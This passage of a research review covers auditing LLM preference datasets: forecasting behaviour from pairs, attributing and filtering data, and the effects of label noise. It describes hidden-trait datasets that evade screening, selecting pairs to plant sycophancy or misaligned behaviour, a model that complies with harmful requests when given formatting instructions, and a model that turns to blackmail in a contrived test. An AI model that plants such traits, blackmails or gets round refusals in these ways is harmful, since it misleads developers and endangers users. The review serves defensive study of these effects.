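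To forecast the changes, they used the model's activations to represent each value as a direction. They then averaged the difference between chosen and rejected activations over the dataset and measured how far the average pointed along each direction. Other researchers had used the same difference to trace behaviour back to individual pairs. They also tried text embeddings and the gradients of the loss. Most forecasts correlated positively with the actual changes, and activations worked best for DPO, but the researchers called their results somewhat inconclusive.

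Refusal explains much of the forecasts' success. For many values, such as respect for intellectual property, the response that expressed the value most strongly in the test was a refusal. A dataset that makes a model refuse less therefore lowers many of these values together. Anyone who knew only whether the model would refuse more or less could have predicted much of the new ranking, although the forecasts sometimes did better. Because many values move together, the 265 values amount to far fewer than 265 independent tests. Even after the researchers rewrote the questions to avoid refusals, the safety-related values tended to move together.

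Forecasts from just 1% of a dataset were about as good as those from all of it. This is to be expected for a preference spread thinly over many pairs, because the average of a few thousand differences is already fairly precise. An audit can therefore forecast broad changes with little compute, but such a small sample would miss narrow ones. A 1% sample of Dolci has about 2,600 pairs, and only about eight would come from the fan-fiction cluster.

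### Simulating training without doing it

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, made forecasts of a different kind by imitating the effect of training inside an untrained model. Their data were ordinary fine-tuning examples, not preference pairs. The method runs the model on each example, records its activations at the last token, and averages them into a single vector h for each layer. While the model answers a test question, the method changes the activations a at every layer to

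a + αh,

where α sets the strength. If the altered model shows a new bias, the researchers predict that training on the data would create it too.

They tested this on datasets that appear unrelated to a particular animal, leader or place but raise a model's preference for it. People and language models had screened out any visible references to the target. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favourite.

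| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicted three of the four directions correctly, which is an achievement because a keyword search and a GPT-4o judge found nothing suspicious in any of these datasets. It was less reliable about the size of the change. Its forecast for Reagan would have suggested a mild bias, but the trained model named Reagan almost every time. The method got the direction wrong for New York City, where the preference fell. Training on a normal dataset lowered that preference too, to 0.8%, so the drop seems to come from fine-tuning in general, which the method does not imitate.

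The forecasts also depend on α. In a smaller test with four Reagan examples, the forecast was 15.6% at α = 1 and 17.6% at α = 2. At α = 3 it was zero, because the model produced nonsense. Wang and colleagues report the best result for values of α between 0 and 8, but a developer who has not yet trained the model would not know which value to trust. The method took about 450 seconds of computing time for the panda data, compared with about 2,500 for training. Every example in these datasets carried the bias, and the researchers expect forecasting to be harder with mixed data.

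### When the model does not follow the pairs

Preference training often doesn't teach a model to give the chosen response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This matters for a forecast based on the pairs, which assumes that the model learns to prefer the chosen responses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) counted how often models gave the chosen response the higher probability during DPO training on HH-RLHF. Until the models began to overfit, training seldom changed which response in a pair was more probable. It mostly widened the gap in pairs that the model already ranked correctly. The largest model was Llama 2 7B, which is small by current standards.

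The DPO loss can fall while the model remains more likely to write the rejected response, because the loss measures change relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model's log probability for the rejected response is 5 higher than for the chosen one. If training narrows this gap to 1 and β is 0.1, the quantity inside σ rises from 0 to 0.4 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.51. DPO now scores the chosen response higher, but the model is still more likely to write the rejected one. An audit can therefore correctly predict the direction of a change without showing whether the new behaviour will appear often enough to notice.

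DPO can also make both responses in a pair less probable, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the pair, and the pair does not determine which ones.

This may explain a failed forecast in the study of values. The researchers trained Olmo 3 on the "harmless" part of HH-RLHF, where the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones. This difference predicted a safer model, but the model became less safe. According to the researchers, this happened because even the chosen responses were much less safe than the model's own. Chehbouni and colleagues found that few of the chosen responses were proper refusals. When neither response in a pair is a refusal, DPO does little to preserve the model's tendency to refuse.

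Yet in Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headers, both responses also had fewer headers than the model usually wrote, and training still moved the model in the direction of the difference between them. The model's starting point seems to matter only in some cases, and an auditor can't identify those cases from any of the statistics described so far.

The study of values found another sign that the starting point matters. When the researchers flipped the labels on a set of Dolci pairs, the model's values changed more, and more predictably, than with the original labels. The differences between chosen and rejected responses were the same size in both runs, so a forecast based on them would be for opposite changes of equal size. But the original labels pushed against the safety habits the model had just learned, while the flipped ones reinforced them.

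### Traits that no reader can see

The panda and Reagan datasets are examples of subliminal learning, in which training data pass on a trait that their content does not mention. If people's preferences worked the same way, a dataset of choices about harmless subjects could carry the annotators' political or cultural opinions, and no audit of the text would reveal them.

Researchers tested for this effect in PRISM with a small experiment. They took about 600 pairs from annotators in each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), using only conversations about neutral subjects. They trained a separate copy of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on each country's pairs with DPO, then compared the models' answers to international opinion surveys with those of people in each country.

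If opinions had transferred, each model should have matched its own country best. The American and British models had a slight advantage on their own country's answers, about 0.02 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and the Chilean and Mexican models had a slight disadvantage, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The American and British models differed a little in style, for instance in how often they used colons and question marks, but a classifier could identify which of the two had written a text only 52.7% of the time. The experiment used a small model and few pairs, so it could easily have missed a weak effect, but it does not support the idea that annotators' opinions spread through neutral choices.

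Preference pairs can pass on hidden traits when someone selects them to do so. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a small Olmo model to score 740,000 pairs from the Tülu 2.5 preference data and picked 25,000 that were expected to pass on either sycophancy or misaligned behaviour. Every model trained on the selected pairs showed more of the intended trait than one trained on a random subset, even though the scoring model was not among those trained. The pairs came from an ordinary dataset, so the effect was due to how they were selected. Blank and colleagues found that neutral-looking Olmo 3 pairs made the model more sycophantic, which suggests that a pair-building recipe can have a similar effect by accident.

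The same paper offers a way to expose such traits before training. The method searches for a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that makes an untrained model fit the preference labels as well as possible. For the selected pairs, the search recovered prompts that reflected the planted trait. An auditor could run this search without suspecting any particular trait, and would get a readable description of a preference that no individual pair reveals.

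## Does removing or relabelling the flagged pairs fix the model?

After an audit flags the pairs that seem to cause an unwanted behaviour, developers can remove them or flip their labels, retrain the model from the same starting point, and see whether the behaviour goes away. Unlike a count or a correlation, this tests whether the pairs are a cause. Developers also need to retrain a comparison model with the same number of random pairs removed, because training on less data can change behaviour too.

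### Tracing a behaviour through OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, ran this test on OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Ai2 had released versions from before and after DPO. Before DPO, the model refused certain harmful requests whether or not the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. After DPO, it still refused the plain requests but often complied when they came with such an instruction. The 32-billion-parameter model changed even more. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so the case is closer to what developers face than a test on deliberately poisoned data.

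To collect examples of the behaviour, the researchers first had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests. They then sampled 100 responses to each, with and without added formatting instructions, from both versions of the model. For 150 requests, harmful responses appeared only after DPO and only with the instructions.

They then described the behaviour and the training pairs in the same terms. Let a(x, y) be the pre-DPO model's internal activations, averaged over response y to prompt x. The calculation is

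behaviour vector v = mean over the 150 requests of ( a(x, response after DPO) − a(x, response before DPO) ),

pair vector u = a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻),

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The similarity is 1 if the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the model changed, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Dividing by the lengths |u| and |v| lets a pair whose responses barely differ rank as high as one whose responses differ a lot.

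To check v, the researchers added it to the pre-DPO model's activations. The model then complied more often with harmful requests that had formatting instructions, but hardly more often with harmful requests that had none. The highest-ranked training pairs, with similarities just under 0.6, had prompts requesting crude or harmful content, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused.

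### Removing, flipping and dropping whole models

Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,000 pairs this way, edited the dataset, and repeated DPO from the same starting point. They tested the new models on 120 requests of the same form from a collection of real conversations. The reductions in this table are relative to DPO on the unedited data.

| Edit | Reduction in harmful responses | Side effects |
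|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | Slightly more needless refusals |
| Flip the labels of the top 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly more needless refusals, slightly lower mathematics score |
| Drop all pairs with a response from any of four models | 84% | No clear change in mathematics score |

The top 30,000 pairs make up only about 8% of the dataset, so their effect was far out of proportion to their number. Flipping a pair should do more than removing it, because in the linear reward model removal subtracts the pair's feature difference d from the sum that determines the first training step, while flipping subtracts 2d.

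Flipping pairs that reward compliance should reduce compliance whether or not the original labels were mistakes. The success of flipping therefore doesn't establish that the dataset contains systematically mislabelled pairs, though Xiao and Aranguri take it as a sign of this. Whether a label is wrong depends on the intended objective. GPT-4o had scored the responses against a rubric, and some developers would want a model to answer a few of the cruder requests.

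The 84% figure is also hard to compare with the other two. Twenty language models had written the responses, and the researchers dropped the four whose chosen responses appeared most often among the top 3,000 pairs. If all 20 models appeared equally often in the pairs, this would remove about 37% of the dataset. Four versions of the ranking also produced four different sets of models to drop. The most effective set came from ranking each pair by its highest similarity to any of the 150 individual examples.

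The study compared the vector ranking with two alternatives. In one, GPT-5-mini rated how toxic each response was, and the researchers ranked pairs by the difference between their two ratings. The other was a gradient method that ranked pairs by how closely their effect on the model's weights matched the effect of training on the 150 examples. The vector ranking worked best when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both alternatives did better at the smallest number tested.

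Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the vector, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the vector, for which the researchers generated and scored about 3.2 million responses. The gradient method used the same 150 examples as the vector, but the judge used none, so the judge may well be the cheapest for a single audit.

### Pairs that pull the other way

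The pairs at the bottom of the ranking, with similarities around −0.6, had a chosen response that refused and a rejected one that complied. Xiao and Aranguri also grouped a random sample of pairs by their similarity to changes in the model's behaviour. One group rewarded complying with harmful requests, and another rewarded refusing them. When requests included formatting instructions, the net effect of training was more compliance.

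A ranking cannot show which lesson is stronger, because the pairs that reward compliance come first however few they are. Suppose that 100,000 pairs are discordant on compliance, and that a reward model sees no other property. Once fully trained, it gives the complying response a chance of winning equal to that response's share of wins in the data. Here are three invented datasets, each edited by removing or flipping 30,000 pairs in which compliance won:

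| Pairs won by compliance / by refusal | Chance that compliance wins | After removal | After flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 / 40,000 | 60% | 43% | 30% |
| 40,000 / 60,000 | 40% | 14% | 10% |
| 100,000 / 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% |

In the second dataset, removal makes the model refuse more even though the dataset as a whole already favoured refusal. Successful removal therefore shows that the removed pairs encouraged compliance, but not that the whole dataset did. For OLMo 2, the evidence of the overall effect comes from comparing the model before and after DPO. To explain that effect, an auditor would count the discordant pairs in both directions, separately for prompts with and without formatting instructions.

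In the third dataset, every pair rewards compliance, so removing some only makes the model learn compliance more slowly. Flipping labels works because it creates pairs with the opposite preference.

The opposing pairs may also explain the rise in needless refusals. Some of the lowest-ranked pairs reward refusing fairly harmless requests, such as one for sarcastic criticism of a television programme. Removing 30,000 pairs from the other side gives these pairs more influence on the model.

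### When removal does no better than chance

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, tried removing data from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage before preference training in which a model learns to imitate example responses. They trained Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that distinguished the trained model from the base model. These included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning politically liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

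For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with an LLM judge, a classifier trained on the model's activations, variants of Goodfire's vector method, and a gradient-based estimate of influence. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. Except for refusal, this rarely worked better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 10% did not make the model use such phrases less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text either. Removal appeared to work in one case, references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had mostly failed to learn to act as an assistant.

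The ranking methods did work in a positive control, a test where the researchers already knew the cause. They mixed 6,000 ordinary conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Training on such advice makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Each method then removed 6,000 examples from the mix.

| Method | Share of removed examples that were bad advice | Misaligned responses after retraining |
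|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based influence | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Vector method | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Activation classifier | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0% |

This task was much easier than the main experiment because half of the data was bad and an LLM judge could recognize nearly all of it. Still, it shows that the failures were not simply due to broken methods.

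Rosser and Lee offer two hypotheses. Training may teach these behaviours through faint signals spread over nearly all the examples, leaving no small set to remove. Or the base model may already have learned them as part of an assistant-like character, which almost any examples of an assistant at work would bring out. In support of the second hypothesis, Olmo 3's base model had already seen assistant-style data, and just starting its answers with "Okay," moved several behaviours towards the trained model's level. When they started training from an earlier version without that exposure, filtering worked somewhat better for the two behaviours they tested.

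Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours. Either hypothesis could explain this, because the coding answers might carry the faint signals too. Refusal, however, did not increase after training on coding problems alone, but did increase once the researchers added the examples their rankings had flagged for it.

Rosser and Lee's experiment was small, using 1% of the SFT data to train a small adapter (a set of added weights) while leaving the original weights fixed. Only 49% of the resulting model's answers counted as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published model, so some behaviours may have been too weakly learned to measure well. The judge was instructed to look for signs of compliance and deference even when the target was comforting language, which may have made its ranking worse. The data were also single responses to imitate rather than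 preference pairs, so the experiment could not test another option developers have with pairs, which is to swap the preferred and rejected responses.

### Replacing responses instead of dropping them

Google DeepMind researchers compared removal with replacement in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026). They trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, with responses from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or the models that Olmo's developers had used. The model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Both behaviours largely disappeared when the Olmo responses were used instead.

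In about 7% of the prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using Olmo's responses for just those prompts, and Gemini's for the rest, removed the date confusion. Dropping those prompts instead had almost no effect on it. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail when they replaced or dropped the 5% of prompts where a response involved role play.

This resembles the invented dataset in which every pair rewards compliance. Removing the flagged pairs leaves examples that still favour the same behaviour, with none against it, while replacing those pairs adds examples of the opposite behaviour. Google DeepMind argues that tracing a behaviour to individual examples makes sense when the behaviour depends on a few of them, but not when any sufficiently large part of the data would produce it.

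### Bad examples with unequal influence

Many attempts to trace behaviour to data use influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. With φ as a measure of the behaviour, θ as the model's weights, L as the training loss, and H as the table of the loss's second derivatives, the influence of example z is

influence(z) = − ∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

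The formula compares the direction in which z pushes the weights with the direction that increases φ, after correcting for the curvature of the loss. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) flipped labels in preference data to plant a bias towards length or sycophancy, then trained a reward model. Influence functions found the flipped pairs better than every other method tested. But they need a set of carefully chosen unbiased examples, so the auditor has to know which bias to look for.

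Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, changed the definition of φ. Influence functions usually measure the model's output on a particular test response, so they often flag examples that merely share words or incidental subjects with it. Concept Influence instead measures how strongly the model's activations point along a vector for a concept, such as "evil". The researchers also show that, with some rough approximations, the formula reduces to

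v · ( a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ),

where y is the training response and y′ is the model's own response to the same prompt. Xiao and Aranguri's ranking has nearly the same form, with the rejected response in place of y′ and a correction for length. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with this shortcut and 1,170 with the full method, not counting the work of estimating H.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on SFT datasets that were half benign and half misaligned. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially lowered the model's "evil" score, and Concept Influence worked best overall. The shortcuts were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice, but unreliable for mathematics problems with mistakes, where the harmful effect appeared in a setting very different from the training data.

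They also used OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. Training on all of its English data raised a base model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that an even simpler shortcut ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Strict filtering didn't reduce instruction-following because the model needed little of the data to learn it, but there was also little harm to remove.

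Auditors can identify bad examples without being able to predict how those examples affect the model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate, and removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, although every example removed was harmful.

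In a second mixture, half good advice and half bad, a safety classifier separated the two almost perfectly, while influence scores were noticeably less accurate. Yet filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by the classifier. Influence scores also depend on the model used to compute them. When Paulo and colleagues filtered one model's data using another model's scores, this helped, but less than using the model's own scores. An auditor who ranks pairs with a small model may therefore miss some of the pairs that matter most to a larger one.

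### Finding the right stage to edit

Editing preference pairs can't be expected to undo a change that came from an earlier stage of training. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested four small models before training, after SFT, and after either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model. All the training used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, and SFT imitated its chosen responses. By the end, the models agreed with stereotypes 150% more often on average. Their accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 25%, and they revealed private information 12% more often. They got better at recognizing morally wrong actions, missing about 40% of them instead of 57%.

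Most of the rise in stereotyping and the loss of truthfulness came from SFT, while most of the privacy leakage came from the preference stage. An audit that compared chosen with rejected responses could therefore miss the main source of the first two problems. Toxicity shows how this can happen. A toxicity detector rated 5.7% of the chosen responses as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. The pairs correctly reward less toxic language, but SFT also teaches the model to imitate the toxic responses among the chosen ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

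Li and colleagues then used influence functions to estimate how much each example had contributed to these changes. The scores mostly matched their expectations for examples they had picked by hand as likely to be harmful. They suggest removing the worst examples, but they did not retrain on the edited data in their main experiments, so an auditor would still need to test whether removing those examples helps.

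The same issue arises in newer models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared two finished Gemini models with versions that had received only SFT after pretraining. The SFT-only versions were very similar to the finished models on most safety tests, which suggests that the later stages changed little. The paper does not extend this finding to other model families, and OLMo 2's refusals clearly changed during DPO. Developers can check which stages affect their own model by testing it before and after each one, which takes much less compute than retraining it.

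### When editing pairs should work

Editing the flagged pairs is most likely to help when the behaviour changed during preference training and a recognizable group of pairs rewards it. Refusal often meets both conditions, and it accounts for most of the clear successes on real preference data. These include OLMo 2, the filtered Dolci pairs and the reward model trained on 1,000 relabelled LMArena pairs. Refusals are common and easy to detect, and when only one response in a pair refuses, the other usually shows the alternative. The evidence is much weaker for broader habits. For example, removing the pairs with web addresses from Dolci barely reduced the number of invented links.

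Removing the flagged pairs may be enough if many of the remaining pairs already reward the intended behaviour. If almost none do, developers need to flip labels or write new responses. Flipping a label is safe only when the rejected response should have been preferred. If the chosen response to a harmless question is rude and the rejected one is a refusal, flipping the label would reward needless refusal instead of rudeness, so a new response would be better.

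When a preference is spread thinly over the whole dataset, developers would do better to change how they build the pairs, for instance by having a different model write the responses. They could also try tie training, which does not require them to identify the responsible pairs.

Developers should try any edit at several sizes and test for side effects. In OLMo 2, the best ranking method for a large removal was not the best for a small one, and an auditor who measured only harmful compliance would have missed the increase in needless refusals.

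## How often does an audit change a conclusion?

Editing the flagged pairs fixed some models and not others, but no published study seems to have estimated how often an audit changes anything. Auditors can't work out the rate from the published audits either, because people seldom write up an audit that found nothing.

Suppose auditors examine 100 datasets and find something important in 10. If they publish 8 of those 10 audits and only 9 of the other 90, nearly half of the published audits will report an important finding, although the true rate is 10%. Published null results are also easy to miss. One is in an appendix to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which checks whether repeated prompts distort comparisons between models in Arena votes. Keeping one judgment per prompt for each pair of models changed no well-sampled margin by more than 0.0007, because almost every prompt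 was already unique.

Auditors also tend to pick datasets and properties they already suspect, and they can study only data they can access. Olmo's pairs appear so often in this literature partly because Ai2 publishes them. Some omissions instead make faults look rarer, since developers who fix a fault before release may never mention it.

### Four things an audit can change

An audit can change any of the following:

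- **The description of the dataset**, meaning what people believe the pairs reward.
- **The decision to train on it**, if developers drop, relabel or rebuild some of the pairs.
- **The trained model's behaviour**, if a model trained on corrected pairs acts differently from one trained on the originals.
- **A published claim**, such as a ranking of models or an explanation of where a habit comes from.

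The description is the easiest to change, since a single count can do it. It can also change even if people judge responses the same way, because an overall figure for sycophancy depends on the mix of claims in the dataset as well as on the labels. For example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found mostly factual claims in HH-RLHF and relatively more claims about morals, relationships and the user's own character in Community Alignment.

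The table covers the main audits of preference pairs described so far. "Model" includes reward models. "Unclear" means the evidence is too weak, or something other than the audited fault could explain the result. A dash means no result described so far shows a change or a test.

| Audit | Description | Decision to train | Model's behaviour | Published claim | Tested by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
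| Argilla: score errors in UltraFeedback | Yes | Yes | Unclear | – | Yes |
| *Olmo 3*: length in its own pairs | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues: a marker in Skywork pairs | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| *Holistic Automated Red Teaming*: safety differences in PKU-SafeRLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Franzone and colleagues: length in legal pairs | Yes | Yes | Unclear | – | Yes |
| Chehbouni and colleagues: failed answers in HH-RLHF | Yes | – | Unclear | – | Yes |
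| Singhal and colleagues: length in three datasets | Yes | – | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Lyu and Rahmani: refusal labels from rules and from a judge | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Revel and colleagues: features rewarded in HH-RLHF | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Findeis and colleagues: traits and principles in several datasets | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Movva and colleagues: refusals in LMArena | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
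| Sharma and colleagues: sycophancy in HH-RLHF | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues: sycophancy in three datasets | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Yang and colleagues: sycophancy in three model families' data | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| *Helpful or Safe?*: safety in UltraFeedback | Unclear | – | – | – | – |
| Blank and colleagues: sycophancy in Olmo 3's pairs | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
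| *Anatomy of Post-Training*: refusals and narrow habits in Dolci | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Xiao and Aranguri: refusals in OLMo 2's pairs | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |

Seventeen of the 18 audits changed the description, as one would expect if auditors publish only when they have something to report. Five changed a decision, and in all five the auditors were about to train on the data themselves. Ten included a retraining test, and six of those clearly changed the model. Five of the six concerned refusals or safety, and the other concerned sycophancy. The table therefore provides little evidence about how often an audit of tone, formatting or accuracy would change a model.

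The four changes to published claims also differ in strength. Singhal and colleagues showed that both the reward model and the reinforcement learning algorithm make responses longer. The two sycophancy studies narrowed broad claims about human feedback. The new LMArena ranking depends on the assumption that a correct refusal should win.

### Five datasets, one reward model

Studies that apply the same check to several datasets are less selective. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored both responses in every pair of five open DPO datasets with FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They counted a pair as confirmed if the chosen response scored higher. They then trained two models, based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on all the pairs and, separately, on the confirmed pairs alone. Before DPO, the models averaged 50.1 and 56.6, respectively, across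 14 benchmarks.

| Dataset | Pairs confirmed | Llama: all pairs → confirmed pairs | Qwen: all pairs → confirmed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO (Tülu 3's pairs) | 70–80% | 54.0 → 54.9 | 59.6 → 60.5 |
| ORPO (a mix of open datasets) | 70–80% | 52.1 → 53.0 | 58.5 → 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 70–80% | 51.4 → 52.9 | 58.4 → 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 70–80% | 50.4 → 51.4 | 57.0 → 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Higher than the others | 50.2 → 50.6 | 58.1 → 58.8 |

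The unconfirmed 20% to 30% are not all labelling errors, because the reward model makes mistakes too. If the labels are right in a share a of pairs, the reward model is right in a share b, and their mistakes are independent, they agree in

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of the pairs. Labels that are 90% accurate and a reward model that is 80% accurate would agree 74% of the time. In that case only 10% of the labels would be wrong. The mistakes may not be independent either, since FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback, which also supplies some of TuluDPO.

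A dataset can have a high share of confirmed pairs and still reward something its designers did not intend. Code-Preference-Pairs, the dataset with the most confirmed pairs, also rewards commenting. Its chosen programs work and have explanatory comments, while its rejected programs have bugs and no comments pointing them out. Djuhera and colleagues found some pairs whose programs do the same thing and differ only in their comments.

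Dropping the unconfirmed pairs helped in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The gain was modest relative to the share of data removed, though for Llama on HelpSteer2 it exceeded the whole benefit of DPO on the original pairs. The gains were also uneven, with two of the 14 benchmarks accounting for more than half of Llama's improvement on TuluDPO. No control run removed the same number of random pairs, so part of the gain could come from training on less data.

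The researchers also built a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five. They kept confirmed pairs with clear prompts and high-scoring chosen responses, and removed duplicates. The first version had 170,000 pairs and scored 54.2 on Llama and 60.5 on Qwen. They then added about 20,000 pairs on mathematics, code, reasoning and factual questions, where this version was weak. The final dataset is 30% smaller than TuluDPO but scored 56.0 on Llama and 62.1 on Qwen, compared with TuluDPO's 54.0 and 59.6. It also beat TuluDPO on six other models.

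Most of the improvement came from the added pairs rather than the first round of filtering. Because the researchers chose those pairs after seeing the benchmark results, the final scores probably somewhat overstate how well the recipe works. In a separate test, a mixture filtered only by the reward model scored 51.7 and 57.8, below unfiltered TuluDPO. The balance of tasks seems to have mattered at least as much as the disputed labels.

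### How many wrong labels can training tolerate?

Some mislabelled pairs do little harm because the correct ones outvote them. Suppose people would choose response A over response B with probability P, and a random share f of labels is flipped. The chance that the dataset marks A as chosen becomes

P′ = 0.5 + (1 − 2f)(P − 0.5).

With P = 0.9 and f = 0.3, P′ is 0.66. A is still the favourite, so a reward model with unlimited data would still rank the two correctly, but A's lead in score would fall from 2.2 to about 0.7. Mean differences between chosen and rejected responses are multiplied by 1 − 2f, which is 0.4 here. For a weak preference, the dataset would need about six times as many pairs (1 / 0.4²) to show the difference as clearly as before.

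In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested this on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and PKU-SafeRLHF. They flipped labels at random and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. As the formula implies, their predictions drifted towards 50% instead of reversing.

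The lower figure is worse than it sounds because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of that is right only about 55% of the time.

Accuracy also doesn't show how much confidence a reward model has lost. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), which used HH-RLHF, found that swapping 16% of the labels halved the chosen response's average lead for one reward model, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one. The reward models also relied more on length as the labels became noisier. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of the labels were swapped, even though such labels carry no information about length or anything else. Random label errors can therefore strengthen a bias that comes from somewhere other than the labels.

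Language models trained with DPO seem more sensitive to flipped labels than reward model accuracy suggests. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a score of 50 means a model is as good as one trained on clean labels. Ordinary DPO scored 45.9 with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5 with 30%. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports a similar decline on school mathematics problems, where DPO's win rate fell from 58.7% with clean labels to 56.2%, 47.6% and 42.1% with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped.

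Label noise affects some properties less than others. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 under several noise conditions. Their accuracy on safety questions was 89.7% with the original labels and stayed above 74% in every condition except fully random labels.

An auditor who finds 10% of labels wrong should therefore check whether the errors are random, because real errors often aren't. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports noise estimates for common preference datasets ranging from a small share to nearly half, and says that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Errors concentrated on one kind of prompt could erase the signal there while leaving the dataset's overall accuracy high.

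### When the errors all point the same way

*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) shows what can happen when the changed labels follow a pattern. It compares two datasets built from the same responses, one from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B for each of 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In the first dataset, a reward model picked the chosen response, which was Gemma's about 70% of the time. In the second, Gemma's response was always chosen because Gemma is the stronger model, so about 30% of the labels differed between the two datasets.

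The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length. For comparison, it includes pairs in which the model being trained wrote both responses.

| Training pairs | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Both responses from the model itself, labelled by the reward model | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma and Mistral, labelled by the reward model | 14.1% | 20.0% |
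| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 13.3% | 10.3% |

Always choosing Gemma's response left the smaller model worse than before training. The two sources differed consistently in style, such as how often they used emojis, and the trained models picked up those differences. But on Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended prompts, the smaller model did slightly better with Gemma always chosen (14.9% against 13.6%). Geng and colleagues also got good results from always choosing a larger model's response.

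Huang and Goyal used these datasets to develop a score for how much of the difference within a pair is useful. Let r be the chosen response's lead according to a reward model. Let e be the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and p the gap between their log probabilities under the starting model. The score, called the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), is

DCRM = ( σ(r) − 0.5 ) / ( e + p + 1 ).

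It is high when the chosen response is clearly better but the two responses are otherwise similar. It also favours short responses, because e tends to grow with length.

Across many trained models, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward lead alone, and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. DCRM therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in improvement, and either distance alone, which measures how different the responses are, predicts it nearly as well.

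The researchers then used DCRM to choose new pairs from responses they already had. With Gemma and Mistral responses, this raised Llama-3.2-1B's win rate from 20.0% to 24.5%. The reward lead matters to the score because nearly identical pairs are of little use if neither response is better. When the researchers left it out and retrained Llama-2-7B on its own responses, the model's win rate was 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full score.

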